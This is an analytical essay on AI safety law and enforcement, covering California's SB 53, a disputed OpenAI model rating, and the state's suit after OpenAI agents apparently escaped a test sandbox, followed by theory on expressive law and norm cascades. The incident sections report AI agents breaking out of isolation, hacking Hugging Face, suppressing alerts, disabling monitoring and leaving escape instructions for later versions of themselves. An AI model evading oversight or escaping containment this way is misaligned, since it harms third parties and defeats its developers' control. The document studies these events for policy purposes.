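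OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

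The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, doubted that it could disprove that reading in court, or had more urgent work.

Even without an outcome, the dispute shows a difficulty in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. The Attorney General would have had to prove what OpenAI's own sentence meant, over OpenAI's objections. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a developer may choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release. A company that seriously feared the penalty would probably have had a lawyer compare the framework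 with the release plan and make that change. Either OpenAI was sure of its reading, or the risk of a fine did not yet influence its decisions much.

The dispute may also have taught developers the wrong lesson, that rating their models less cautiously can help them avoid a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by rating the model High when it was unsure. If it had chosen a lower rating, the question of extra safeguards would not have come up.

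### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that AI agents had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. California's law on severe AI risks, SB 53, was in force at the time, but its disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays reporting by Politico. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the break-in caused no harm on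 that scale.

Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore relied on older, more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, and the opening of the state's case does not mention SB 53. The state could still use the Act indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one.

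In the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of both dangerous conduct and deception. He alleges that the company removed protections from its experimental models, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and did not supervise them properly. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he calls this a public nuisance because it endangered critical infrastructure and the public. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI told the public, but the state will have to persuade a court that a company's internal experiments can endanger the public at large. To support the claim, the state lists later discoveries, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

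The accusation of deception rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. California has to show only that these would probably mislead the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on them. The state first needs to identify an assurance definite enough to be false. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, with constant oversight. The state also needs evidence that the company behaved differently. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

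A voluntary promise can become enforceable under consumer law even if no safety law requires it. "We monitor every test" is false as soon as one test goes unwatched, while "we are working to improve our monitoring" can hardly be false. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, or to advise publishing nothing. SB 53, however, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which can become evidence under consumer law as well as under SB 53 itself.

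Being open about safety problems carries a similar risk. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including a report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI seems to have been more guarded with the state than with the public. In the complaint, the state accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Boone that the company had been transparent about the incident, was engaging constructively with the Attorney General and was being singled out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

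Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties on OpenAI, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Unlike a capped fine, the sum OpenAI would have to give up would grow with its gain. But the court would have to work out how much the company earned by testing carelessly, which may be very hard for models it had not yet released.

### Which came first

OpenAI was under legal pressure before the attack. In June, a coalition of state attorneys general was already asking it about a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). By November, at least eight states were also suing it over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and adults. The table compares the main legal steps that bear on the attack with what OpenAI did.

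| Date in 2026 | Enforcers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Announces the attack on Hugging Face |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general demand that it keep its records and stop certain tests | |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 21 August | | Asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena; the EU sends its first requests to providers | |
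| September | California announces a formal investigation | |
| 20 September | | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | | Press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | Reports that it has notified 100 outside organisations of incidents |
| 14 October | Press reports EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | |
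| October | | Reports that it monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models |
| 16 November | California sues | |

The suit cannot have caused any of the changes in the table, because all of them came before it. California's subpoena cannot explain the two pauses either, because both began before the state served it. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) places the start of the formal investigation in September, after the first pause and possibly before the second. Any legal explanation of the August pause therefore has to rest on the letter of 3 August or on what OpenAI expected enforcers to do.

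Fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven kinds of records, including notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves and staff complaints about safeguards. They also told it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Alabama's attorney general followed up with a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

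In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to release. This was not what the attorneys general had asked for. The Next Web reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after this pause while smaller work continued. OpenAI also announced in August that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access, tightening control of model weights and using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

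The second pause went further, covering both training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the immediate cause as a research model gaining limited internet access. The pause ended on 1 October, the day after California served its subpoena. Shortly before the pause ended, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

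### Legal fear, reputation or alarm

Fear of the law fits the general timing of OpenAI's actions better than it fits the details. By early August, OpenAI had reason to expect several investigations, and a company in that position will want to show a court that it acted quickly. It may have known more than the public did. Bonta said in September that his office had been engaged with the incident since the start, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of a Politico report. The summary also mentions a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to Bonta in return for his clearing its restructuring. If OpenAI feared that he would enforce that agreement, it would have taken little comfort from the fact that SB 53 does not cover the attack.

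But if legal fear had been the main motive, OpenAI would probably have begun with the tests that 15 attorneys general had told it to stop. It would also have had little reason to ask California, on 21 August, to make SB 53 stricter by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had declined to support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. The request is weaker evidence of conviction than it may seem, because OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its monitoring and a wider law would put the same burden on its rivals. The company also defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

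OpenAI has acknowledged that it cares about its reputation. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said it was "in our self-interest" that people feel the company builds its products safely, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He was speaking about nonbinding commitments that AI companies had just made to the White House. Pranav Dixit, a journalist at Business Insider, read the August pause more cynically, as OpenAI advertising the power of its unreleased models and then taking credit for slowing them down.

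In section 1's comparison of fast and slow duties, early disclosure counts as evidence that developers act on norms or concern for their reputation. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to reveal the attack, but OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself and reported it to the FBI. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures are more informative. Both companies disclosed similar breakouts within days, although the Californian rules that did not cover OpenAI's attack would presumably not have covered theirs. They may have felt that developers owed one another and the public that information, or they may have wanted to publish before a journalist or a victim did. OpenAI later notified 100 organisations, which went well beyond what publicity required, but it was under investigation by then.

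Concern for reputation is less likely to prompt changes that outsiders can't see. Outsiders would rarely know if OpenAI left some training runs unmonitored, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, took part in a three-week test of the company's monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring of every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving critics deep access, but it also dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the contact for METR and for Redwood Research, another organisation that studied the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the three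 had mishandled sensitive information. Even so, other employees may conclude that helping outside critics is risky.

Alarm at the incidents best explains the timing. The August pause came four weeks after OpenAI announced the attack, the September pause followed another model's unexpected access to the internet, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed the company's own tests. No enforcer is on record as asking for any of these steps, and each delayed work on products. An employee of Google DeepMind, which had no part in the attack, told Dixit that the breakouts were a wake-up call to make training environments more secure.

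OpenAI had warnings before July, which is a serious objection to this explanation. The attorneys general cite reports that agents had left instructions for escaping the company's controls, and that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. The Next Web describes a breakout that went on for months before the attack. If concern about dangerous models were enough to make OpenAI pause, it should have paused then. It did so only after an outside company had caught its agents and the whole industry knew. The warnings may never have reached the people who could stop a training run, in which case the attack supplied information the company had lacked. Or perhaps those people already knew, and OpenAI paused because the consequences of continuing had changed.

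Alarm and fear of the law are also hard to separate inside a company. A manager worried about another escape is thinking of the victims, the headlines and the lawsuits at once, and will order the same safeguards for all three reasons. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that formal penalties for breaking AI safety rules had little to do with the changes, because the attack fell outside SB 53 and it was doubtful whether the AI Act covered it. The legal pressure that did exist came mainly from general consumer and nuisance law, and from officials willing to use it in a new way.

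OpenAI is also a poor guide to how other developers will respond, since few of them have had an attack of their own to alarm them. The same DeepMind employee did not expect competitors to follow OpenAI's example and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. For those companies, California's suit is the clearest sign so far that an accident during testing can end in court. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, too recent to have visibly changed how they test their models.

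## How a law can change behaviour without punishment

Most economic research on law assumes, as Becker did, that people comply to avoid sanctions. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, accepts that sanctions work but argues that a law can also change behaviour by changing what people expect others to do. If the government of a country with no custom about which side of the road to drive on announces "Drive on the right", most drivers will keep right even without police, because each expects the others to do so and nobody wants a collision.

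Legal scholars have described three ways a law can have this expressive effect. It can give people something to coordinate on, inform them about risks or other people's attitudes, or change what they think is right. Each depends on different conditions, some of which AI companies meet better than others.

### Coordination, information and values

The economist Thomas Schelling studied focal points, the options people choose because each expects the others to choose them. McAdams and Nadler (2008) retell one of his examples in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*. The traffic lights fail at a busy junction, and a bystander steps out to direct the cars. Two drivers meet there, and each would like to go first, but both want to avoid a crash. When the bystander signals one of them to stop, that driver expects the other to go and therefore stops, although the bystander has no authority and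 can't punish anyone.

A legal rule can do what the bystander does only if everyone involved wants to avoid the same outcome and the rule is public and clear enough for people to read it the same way. It is less likely to work where an established custom conflicts with it.

People who already agree to cooperate may still need to agree on how. McAdams and Nadler describe residents of a bay who want to stop overfishing. They could limit licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. They would prefer any of these limits to doing nothing, but they disagree about which is best. AI developers may similarly agree that they should all test for biological risks but disagree about which tests are enough. A law that picked one standard could settle that disagreement without a fine.

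McAdams's other explanation is that a law gives people information. Nadler illustrates this with seat belts in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, drivers learn that legislators think driving without one is dangerous and that other people probably disapprove of those who do it. A driver who doubts the danger may still wear a belt to avoid the disapproval.

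The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Robert Cooter emphasise values. Sunstein argued in 1996 that lawmakers can use a law as a statement of values to shift social norms. According to Cooter, as Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger summarise him in *Law and Norms* (2021), people who feel a duty to obey the law come to regard whatever it forbids as inappropriate. This differs from treating a law as information about danger. If legislators admitted that they had been wrong about the danger of driving without a seat belt, a driver who had relied on their judgement would stop wearing one, while a driver who had come to see it as a duty might carry on.

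### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to run a long safety evaluation before releasing a model or rush the release. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything the developers care about, including profit and safety. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B rushes |
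|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both test. A developer that tests alone loses its customers to the other and gets nothing. The game is therefore an assurance problem. If A thinks B will test with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

testing = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

rushing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Testing brings more than rushing when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, testing brings 2 and rushing brings 2.5, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4 by testing. If a new law raises p to 0.7, testing brings 2.8 and rushing 2.7, so A tests even without a fine. If p stayed at 0.5, the state would need an expected penalty of more than 0.5 on rushing to get the same result.

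The change can sustain itself. If each developer sees the other test, p rises towards 1, where testing brings 4 and rushing only 3. But it can also collapse early, since a rumour that lowers p from 0.7 to 0.65 is enough to make A rush again.

A bigger payoff for rushing makes testing harder to sustain. If a developer that rushes alone gets r instead of 3, testing is the better choice only when p is above 2 ÷ (6 − r). At r = 3.5 the threshold is 0.8, so a law that lifts p to 0.7 is not enough. At r = 4 the threshold reaches 1, and above that rushing is always better, whatever A believes about B. Adding rivals also raises the threshold. If r is 3 but A has five rivals, and a single one rushing would remove the benefit of testing, A would need to think that each will test with a probability of about 0.92, assuming that they decide independently.

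The law professor Eric Posner complains in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that game-theoretic models of norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". The same complaint applies to this game, because both testing and rushing are consistent with it. The game also doesn't explain why a law would raise p. A might expect B to treat the law as a focal point, or might learn from B's support for the bill that B's managers approve of testing. A might think that B's staff feel bound to obey the law. But A might also expect B to test because B fears a fine. In that case, A would be responding to deterrence indirectly, even if A itself could never be fined.

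### Evidence from laboratory games

*Expressive Law* (Bohnet and Cooter, 2003) reports the experiment closest to the two-developer game. Groups played a coordination game in which everyone did best if they all chose the same, riskier option. Without a "law", many groups failed to reach that outcome. Bohnet and Cooter then told some groups that anyone who chose the safer, inferior option had a one-in-ten chance of a 200-cent penalty. They also raised that option's payoff by 20 cents, so its average value stayed the same. Announcing the penalty still made behaviour jump to the better outcome.

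Announcing such a penalty had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. This suggests that the word "penalty" did not work by making people ashamed, because shame should have changed some choices in the prisoner's dilemma too. *Expressive Law* also reports in its abstract that the penalty worked better when fewer players had to cooperate to shift the group towards cooperation. That is encouraging for an industry with few developers, but less so if a single developer can spoil the result for the rest by rushing.

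The penalty may still have deterred some players. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, point out that people who dislike risk would avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 cents even with 20 cents in compensation. Their own experiment had no penalties and used a game with more conflict. Pairs of students chose whether to insist or yield. If only one insisted, that student got $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each got $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

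Before each round, some groups watched the experimenter spin a spinner that pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In other groups, a student leader recommended one of these outcomes by writing it on a blackboard. The experimenters had picked the leaders either at random or for a high score in a quiz. Players were free to ignore the recommendation, whether it came from the spinner or a leader. Eight of the 103 students in the study served as leaders.

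| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader picked at random | 74% |
| Leader picked by quiz | 76% |

The 51 per cent is what chance would produce, since these groups received no recommendation. The spinner result is the strongest evidence because the players could see that the spinner was random. It gave them no information about risks or attitudes and had no moral authority, so only coordination can easily explain the extra 14 percentage points. Afterwards the students also rated opponents who had followed the recommendation as fairer than those who had not, so an arbitrary focal point had begun to look like a norm within an hour.

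In a 2008 study, McAdams and Nadler asked 361 people to imagine a dispute over a stolen cat that another person had bought in good faith. Some participants learned that the law gave the cat to the buyer, while the rest learned that no court had ever decided the question. Both groups learned that the police and courts would do nothing. In the coordination version, the cat might be destroyed if both sides insisted on having it, and mentioning the law reduced the share who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma version, the share fell only from 66 to 64 per cent.

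These figures fit the theory, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The prisoner's dilemma was also an imperfect comparison, because about a fifth of the people in a pilot study had understood it as a coordination problem. Participants who said they had chosen what they deserved almost entirely ignored the law, even when the cat's life was at stake. A developer convinced that it is entitled to release its model may be just as hard to influence. In a second experiment, with 92 law students, McAdams and Nadler found that a default contract term, which the parties could replace, also served as a focal point.

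### Evidence from real laws

Cooter's real-life evidence was anecdotal. Dog owners in Berkeley apparently began cleaning up after their animals once the city required it, although hardly anyone enforced the rule. In *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, Funk (2007) looked for better evidence in Switzerland, where some of the 26 cantons had made voting a legal duty. Five cantons backed the duty with a token fine, usually under a dollar, and four of them abolished both the duty and the fine at different times.

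Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across the Swiss cantons from 1951 to 1999. According to the 2004 working version of the study, turnout fell by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points after cantons abolished compulsory voting. It fell by 5 to nearly 20 points in Aargau, St Gallen and Thurgau, but there was no significant effect in Zurich. The loss of the fine is unlikely to explain the drop, because postal voting removed a much larger burden than the fine had imposed and yet did not raise turnout.

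The study covers only four changes of law, and some are hard to interpret. St Gallen and Thurgau introduced postal voting at the same time as they abolished the duty to vote. In Zurich, turnout had been falling unusually fast beforehand, so the canton may have abolished a duty that people were already ignoring. The study also doesn't show what a law can do with no enforcement at all. Funk excluded another eight cantons that had a duty to vote but no fine, partly because their citizens might have forgotten about the duty. Where there was a fine, the small yearly bill may have kept people aware of it.

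The Swiss result makes repeal harder to use as a test for deterrence, because the penalty was trivial and many people still stopped voting after the repeal. Their sense of duty, or their expectation of what their neighbours would think, seems to have depended on the law remaining in force. If California repealed SB 53 and developers then cut back their testing, the cause could be the removal of the fine or of the official statement of what the state expects.

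Turnout is a measure of behaviour, so Funk could only infer that norms had changed. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) measured norms directly when they studied the US Supreme Court's ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. The ruling changed what people thought other Americans accepted, but not people's own attitudes. This supports McAdams's information route more than a change of values. It also suggests that a law might lead a company's managers to do safety testing they still privately think excessive, because they now believe that everyone else expects it.

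A well-known court case brings news coverage and public argument, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the ruling itself. Lane and colleagues note that every study of a change in the law has this problem. They avoided it by studying legal thresholds. Where the blood alcohol limit is 0.08 per cent, driving at 0.081 per cent is illegal and driving at 0.079 per cent is not, though the two acts are practically the same. If people judge them very differently, the law is almost certainly the reason.

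Lane and colleagues described acts just inside and just outside legal limits and asked participants to judge how socially appropriate they were. In one version of the experiment, they paid participants for matching other people's answers, so that they would report the shared norm rather than their own opinion. Approval dropped sharply at the legal limit for sex with minors, sales of alcohol to minors and undeclared imports of cash. The effects were weak or absent for drink-driving and speeding. Approval did not drop in this way at arbitrary thresholds with no basis in law. The final version of the paper, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. A later experiment with about 4,000 people, by Goerges, Lane and colleagues, confirmed that laws influence norms.

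This is the cleanest evidence that a law can change a norm, though it concerns people's judgements rather than their actions. The effect also varies a good deal between laws. Lane and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether people see a breach as intentional and think the authorities could detect it. In their model, someone who breaks a law despite the risk of punishment reveals a lack of concern for others, and people think less of them for it. The penalty is then part of what makes the breach shameful. This is discouraging for AI rules, because outsiders can rarely detect a skipped evaluation.

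Hayden's *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation* compares similar seat-belt laws that took effect in Illinois and Yugoslavia in 1985. In Illinois the public objected, opponents fought the law in court and the police hardly enforced it. In Yugoslavia nobody challenged the law and the police enforced it strictly. Yet far more people complied in Illinois. The two places have such different histories that the comparison can't isolate the law's effect, but strict policing in Yugoslavia was not enough to raise compliance to the Illinois level.

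Differences in penalties also do not fully explain why seat-belt use varies between American states, according to a 2011 study by Wittlin that Lane and colleagues cite. Wittlin found that a seat-belt law in one state also affected neighbouring states. Police could not fine drivers for breaking another state's law, so deterrence is a poor explanation for this effect.

### Force in the background

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that laws achieve much without force. In *The Force of Law* (2015), he argues that people generally do what they want or think right unless something external stops them. He sees no evidence that they willingly set aside their own judgement to obey a law they consider mistaken. Schauer also counts it as coercion when a law works through other people's disapproval. Nadler quotes him as describing the state in such cases as "outsourcing its coercive power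 to private actors".

Nadler concedes part of this. A doctor who believes in assisted dying but refuses to help a patient die is probably afraid of prosecution. But strong disagreement with a law is unusual. A small business owner who asks which licence they need mostly wants to do things properly, and a driver at a stop sign mostly wants to avoid a crash. Nadler also objects that if disapproval counts as coercion, nearly all of social life does too, and the word loses most of its meaning.

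Part of this dispute is about labels, and it is settled by counting disapproval as an informal sanction. Schauer's harder challenge is that the expectations and the disapproval might fade if the state never punished anyone. The spinner experiment shows that expectations can form without enforcement. But the players had only a dollar or two at stake, and the evidence on legal thresholds suggests that disapproval is weaker where people doubt that the authorities can detect a breach. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that much of a law's expressive impact depends on how the state enforces it. If an attorney general sues only after a public scandal, for example, developers may conclude that scandals are what matter.

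Roy (2025) argues in *Can Laws Send the Right Message* that unenforced laws also reduce the influence of later laws. People who see others flout many laws learn that the state doesn't mean to enforce them and that nobody expects compliance. If developers see rivals ignore their own published frameworks without consequences, a legislature may find it harder to establish its next AI law as a norm.

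Nadler's own criticism of McAdams is that people care more about what their own group thinks than about what the public thinks. In Turkey, where seat belts are compulsory, people who believed that those important to them approved of seat belts were more likely to wear them, but believing that belts save lives did not predict use. Vaccine mandates similarly have little influence on parents whose friends reject vaccines. A law can even backfire when a group sees it as an attack, as when Americans buy more guns because they expect new restrictions. In *Inexpressive Law*, Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010) also conclude from a mathematical model that a new law can fail to have its expressive effect if it conflicts with entrenched norms.

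A government sometimes does better by not mentioning its values. Many American proposals to tax sugary drinks failed because voters resented attempts to improve their habits. Philadelphia's mayor got a tax passed in 2016 by presenting it as a way to fund pre-school places and parks, and avoided talking about obesity. Similarly, a company that thinks its critics exaggerate AI risks may accept a duty to report incidents more readily if legislators don't justify it by warning of catastrophe.

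### From individuals to AI companies

The people in these studies were making personal choices that required little of them. Voting takes an hour, fastening a belt takes a second, and the scenario with the cat was hypothetical. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, a developer earned $20 million by skipping an evaluation. In the two-developer game, the more a developer gains by rushing alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will test for testing to be the better choice. Expressive effects are therefore most likely where compliance costs a company little, for example in how it reports incidents or describes its tests, and least likely where a law requires it to hold back a finished model.

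Companies know the law better than individuals do. Roy cites a 2008 survey in which fewer than half of Germans had heard of a workplace harassment policy that was then two years old. When people are unsure what a law requires, they tend to guess from what those around them do, so a bad custom can shape their idea of the law. A large AI developer has lawyers who read each new statute, including some who commented on the drafts. But their knowledge may not reach the people who run the tests, who may also assume that whatever their colleagues do is legal.

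Nadler's argument applies most directly to engineers. Their standards probably come more from colleagues and researchers at rival companies than from legislators, much as British employees in the surveys Roy describes judged harassment by what they saw at work. A law could still help an engineer who already has doubts. McAdams uses the example of a smoking ban, which gives non-smokers the confidence to confront a smoker, who may then decide not to light up. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a test was too short can point to the company's legal duty to follow its framework, which is easier than accusing a manager of carelessness. SB 53 makes such an objection safer by protecting employees who disclose dangers, although that protection depends on the state's willingness to enforce it.

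A law is most likely to influence managers who run releases and compliance by helping them coordinate. Many of them resemble Nadler's business owner. They have no strong view about whether an incident report should take three days or fifteen, but they want to do what similar companies do. A clear deadline gives them an answer. SB 53 is a much poorer focal point for testing, because it lets each developer write its own standards. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed even about what OpenAI's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The EU's Code of Practice offers a common text, which should make it easier for managers at different companies to expect the same things of one another. However, Meta refused to sign it, which shows that publicity alone does not make a text a focal point.

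A legislature has little to teach a leading developer's board about the dangers of its own models, because the company has usually run more tests on them than anyone else. Nor would Anthropic's directors learn anything new from SB 53's finding about industry best practice. A board might learn more from a law about attitudes, such as how much risk voters and legislators will tolerate, but it would learn much of this before the law passes, from hearings, amendments and votes.

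Some of what developers have done since 2025 fits these routes, though all of it has other possible explanations. Many may have signed the Code of Practice early because it had become a focal point. SB 53 may have helped make disclosure the expected response to an incident, which would explain why Anthropic and Meta reported their breakouts so quickly. But OpenAI's example could have had the same effect without any law.

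Developers' lobbying is better evidence of the limits of expression. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's later request to extend it both fit the two-developer game, in which a company gains if its rivals also have to take care. But developers had already stated publicly what they expected of one another in the Seoul commitments. If those commitments had made each company confident enough in its rivals, Anthropic would have had less reason to support a law with penalties.

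Researchers could test the effect on norms more directly with the threshold method. They could ask staff at several AI companies how most of their colleagues would judge a developer that reported a serious incident on day 14, and one that reported it on day 16, and pay them for matching one another's answers. A sharp drop in approval after California's 15-day deadline, but not after an arbitrary one, would show that the law had influenced the judgments of colleagues, whose opinion matters most to an engineer. Researchers would need access to the companies' internal decisions to find out whether that opinion ever delays a release.

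## Norm cascades and the spread of safety frameworks among AI companies

In the two-developer game, each company had to guess what its rival would do. In a larger industry, a company can often wait until enough others have adopted a practice and then follow. Safety frameworks may have spread this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most did so before any law required it. The practice might outlast the laws that now require it if the companies were following one another, but probably not if they were all preparing for regulation.

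### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked why two very similar crowds can behave differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group they would have to see join a riot before they joined too. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, for instance because the police are less likely to arrest any one person in a large crowd. He suggested that the same reasoning could apply to strikes, new technologies and walking out of a boring lecture.

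If r(t) is the share of people taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current share takes part in the next period, and the process stops when the share no longer changes. In a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds, counted in people, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Because two almost identical crowds can behave so differently, Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a group ends up doing.

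The same thing can happen with ten AI companies. Suppose each would adopt a safety framework once a certain number of others have, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first company adopts alone, and adoption stops there because each remaining company needs at least two others to have adopted first.

Now suppose that a law compels only the most reluctant company, the one with threshold 9. Two companies then have frameworks, which is enough for both companies with threshold 2 to adopt them. With four frameworks in place, the companies with thresholds 3 and 4 adopt them too, which makes six. The next two companies follow, which makes eight, and then the last two. If the legislature later repeals the law, the reluctant company keeps its framework because nine others still have one.

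The law could end even sooner, once both companies with threshold 2 have joined. Those two and the first company make three adopters, enough to bring in the company with threshold 3 and restart the process without the reluctant one. But a law that compelled only the first company would achieve nothing, because that company had already adopted.

In Granovetter's original model, people who adopt a behavior never drop it. If companies can drop a practice when too few others follow it, abandonment can also cascade, and the result depends on which company drops the practice first.

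| Event | Number of companies with a framework | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 1 | 1 |
| A law compels the company with threshold 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 10 |
| Repeal after all ten have adopted | 10 | 10 |
| The company with threshold 9 then leaves for good | 9 | 9 |
| The company with threshold 5 leaves for good instead | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5 |
| The company with threshold 0 leaves for good instead | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0 |

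If the most reluctant company leaves, the others stay, because none of them needed it to take part. If the first company leaves, the company with threshold 9 sees only eight others and drops out, which leaves too few for the company with threshold 8, and so on until none remain. A practice that spread from one enthusiastic company can therefore disappear if that company changes its mind. Real companies would probably not drop out in such a regular sequence, because a company that has hired a safety team has less reason to abandon its framework than it had to delay writing one.

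Chance also affects cascades. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act afterward, and also let them drop out. A little randomness could restart a stalled cascade, for example if a new chief executive published a safety framework without waiting for rivals. It can also lead someone to drop out by mistake, which makes others more likely to drop out.

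A cascade does not show that companies share a norm. In Granovetter's model, a company might follow the others because it thinks they are right, because its customers have started asking for a framework, or because it does not want to be the only company without one. Granovetter was arguing against the assumption that people who act alike must share a belief.

### From a new norm to a habit

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread between countries in three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new norm, though many norms never get past this stage. Once a critical mass of governments has adopted it, the norm cascades, as others imitate the leaders to gain legitimacy, conform or think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

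The spread of women's suffrage fits this pattern. Between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, twenty countries adopted it, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest a way to detect a norm without relying on compliance. People who break a norm usually feel obliged to explain themselves. For example, the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to do so if nobody had objected to mines. By this test, a norm can exist even while companies are breaking it.

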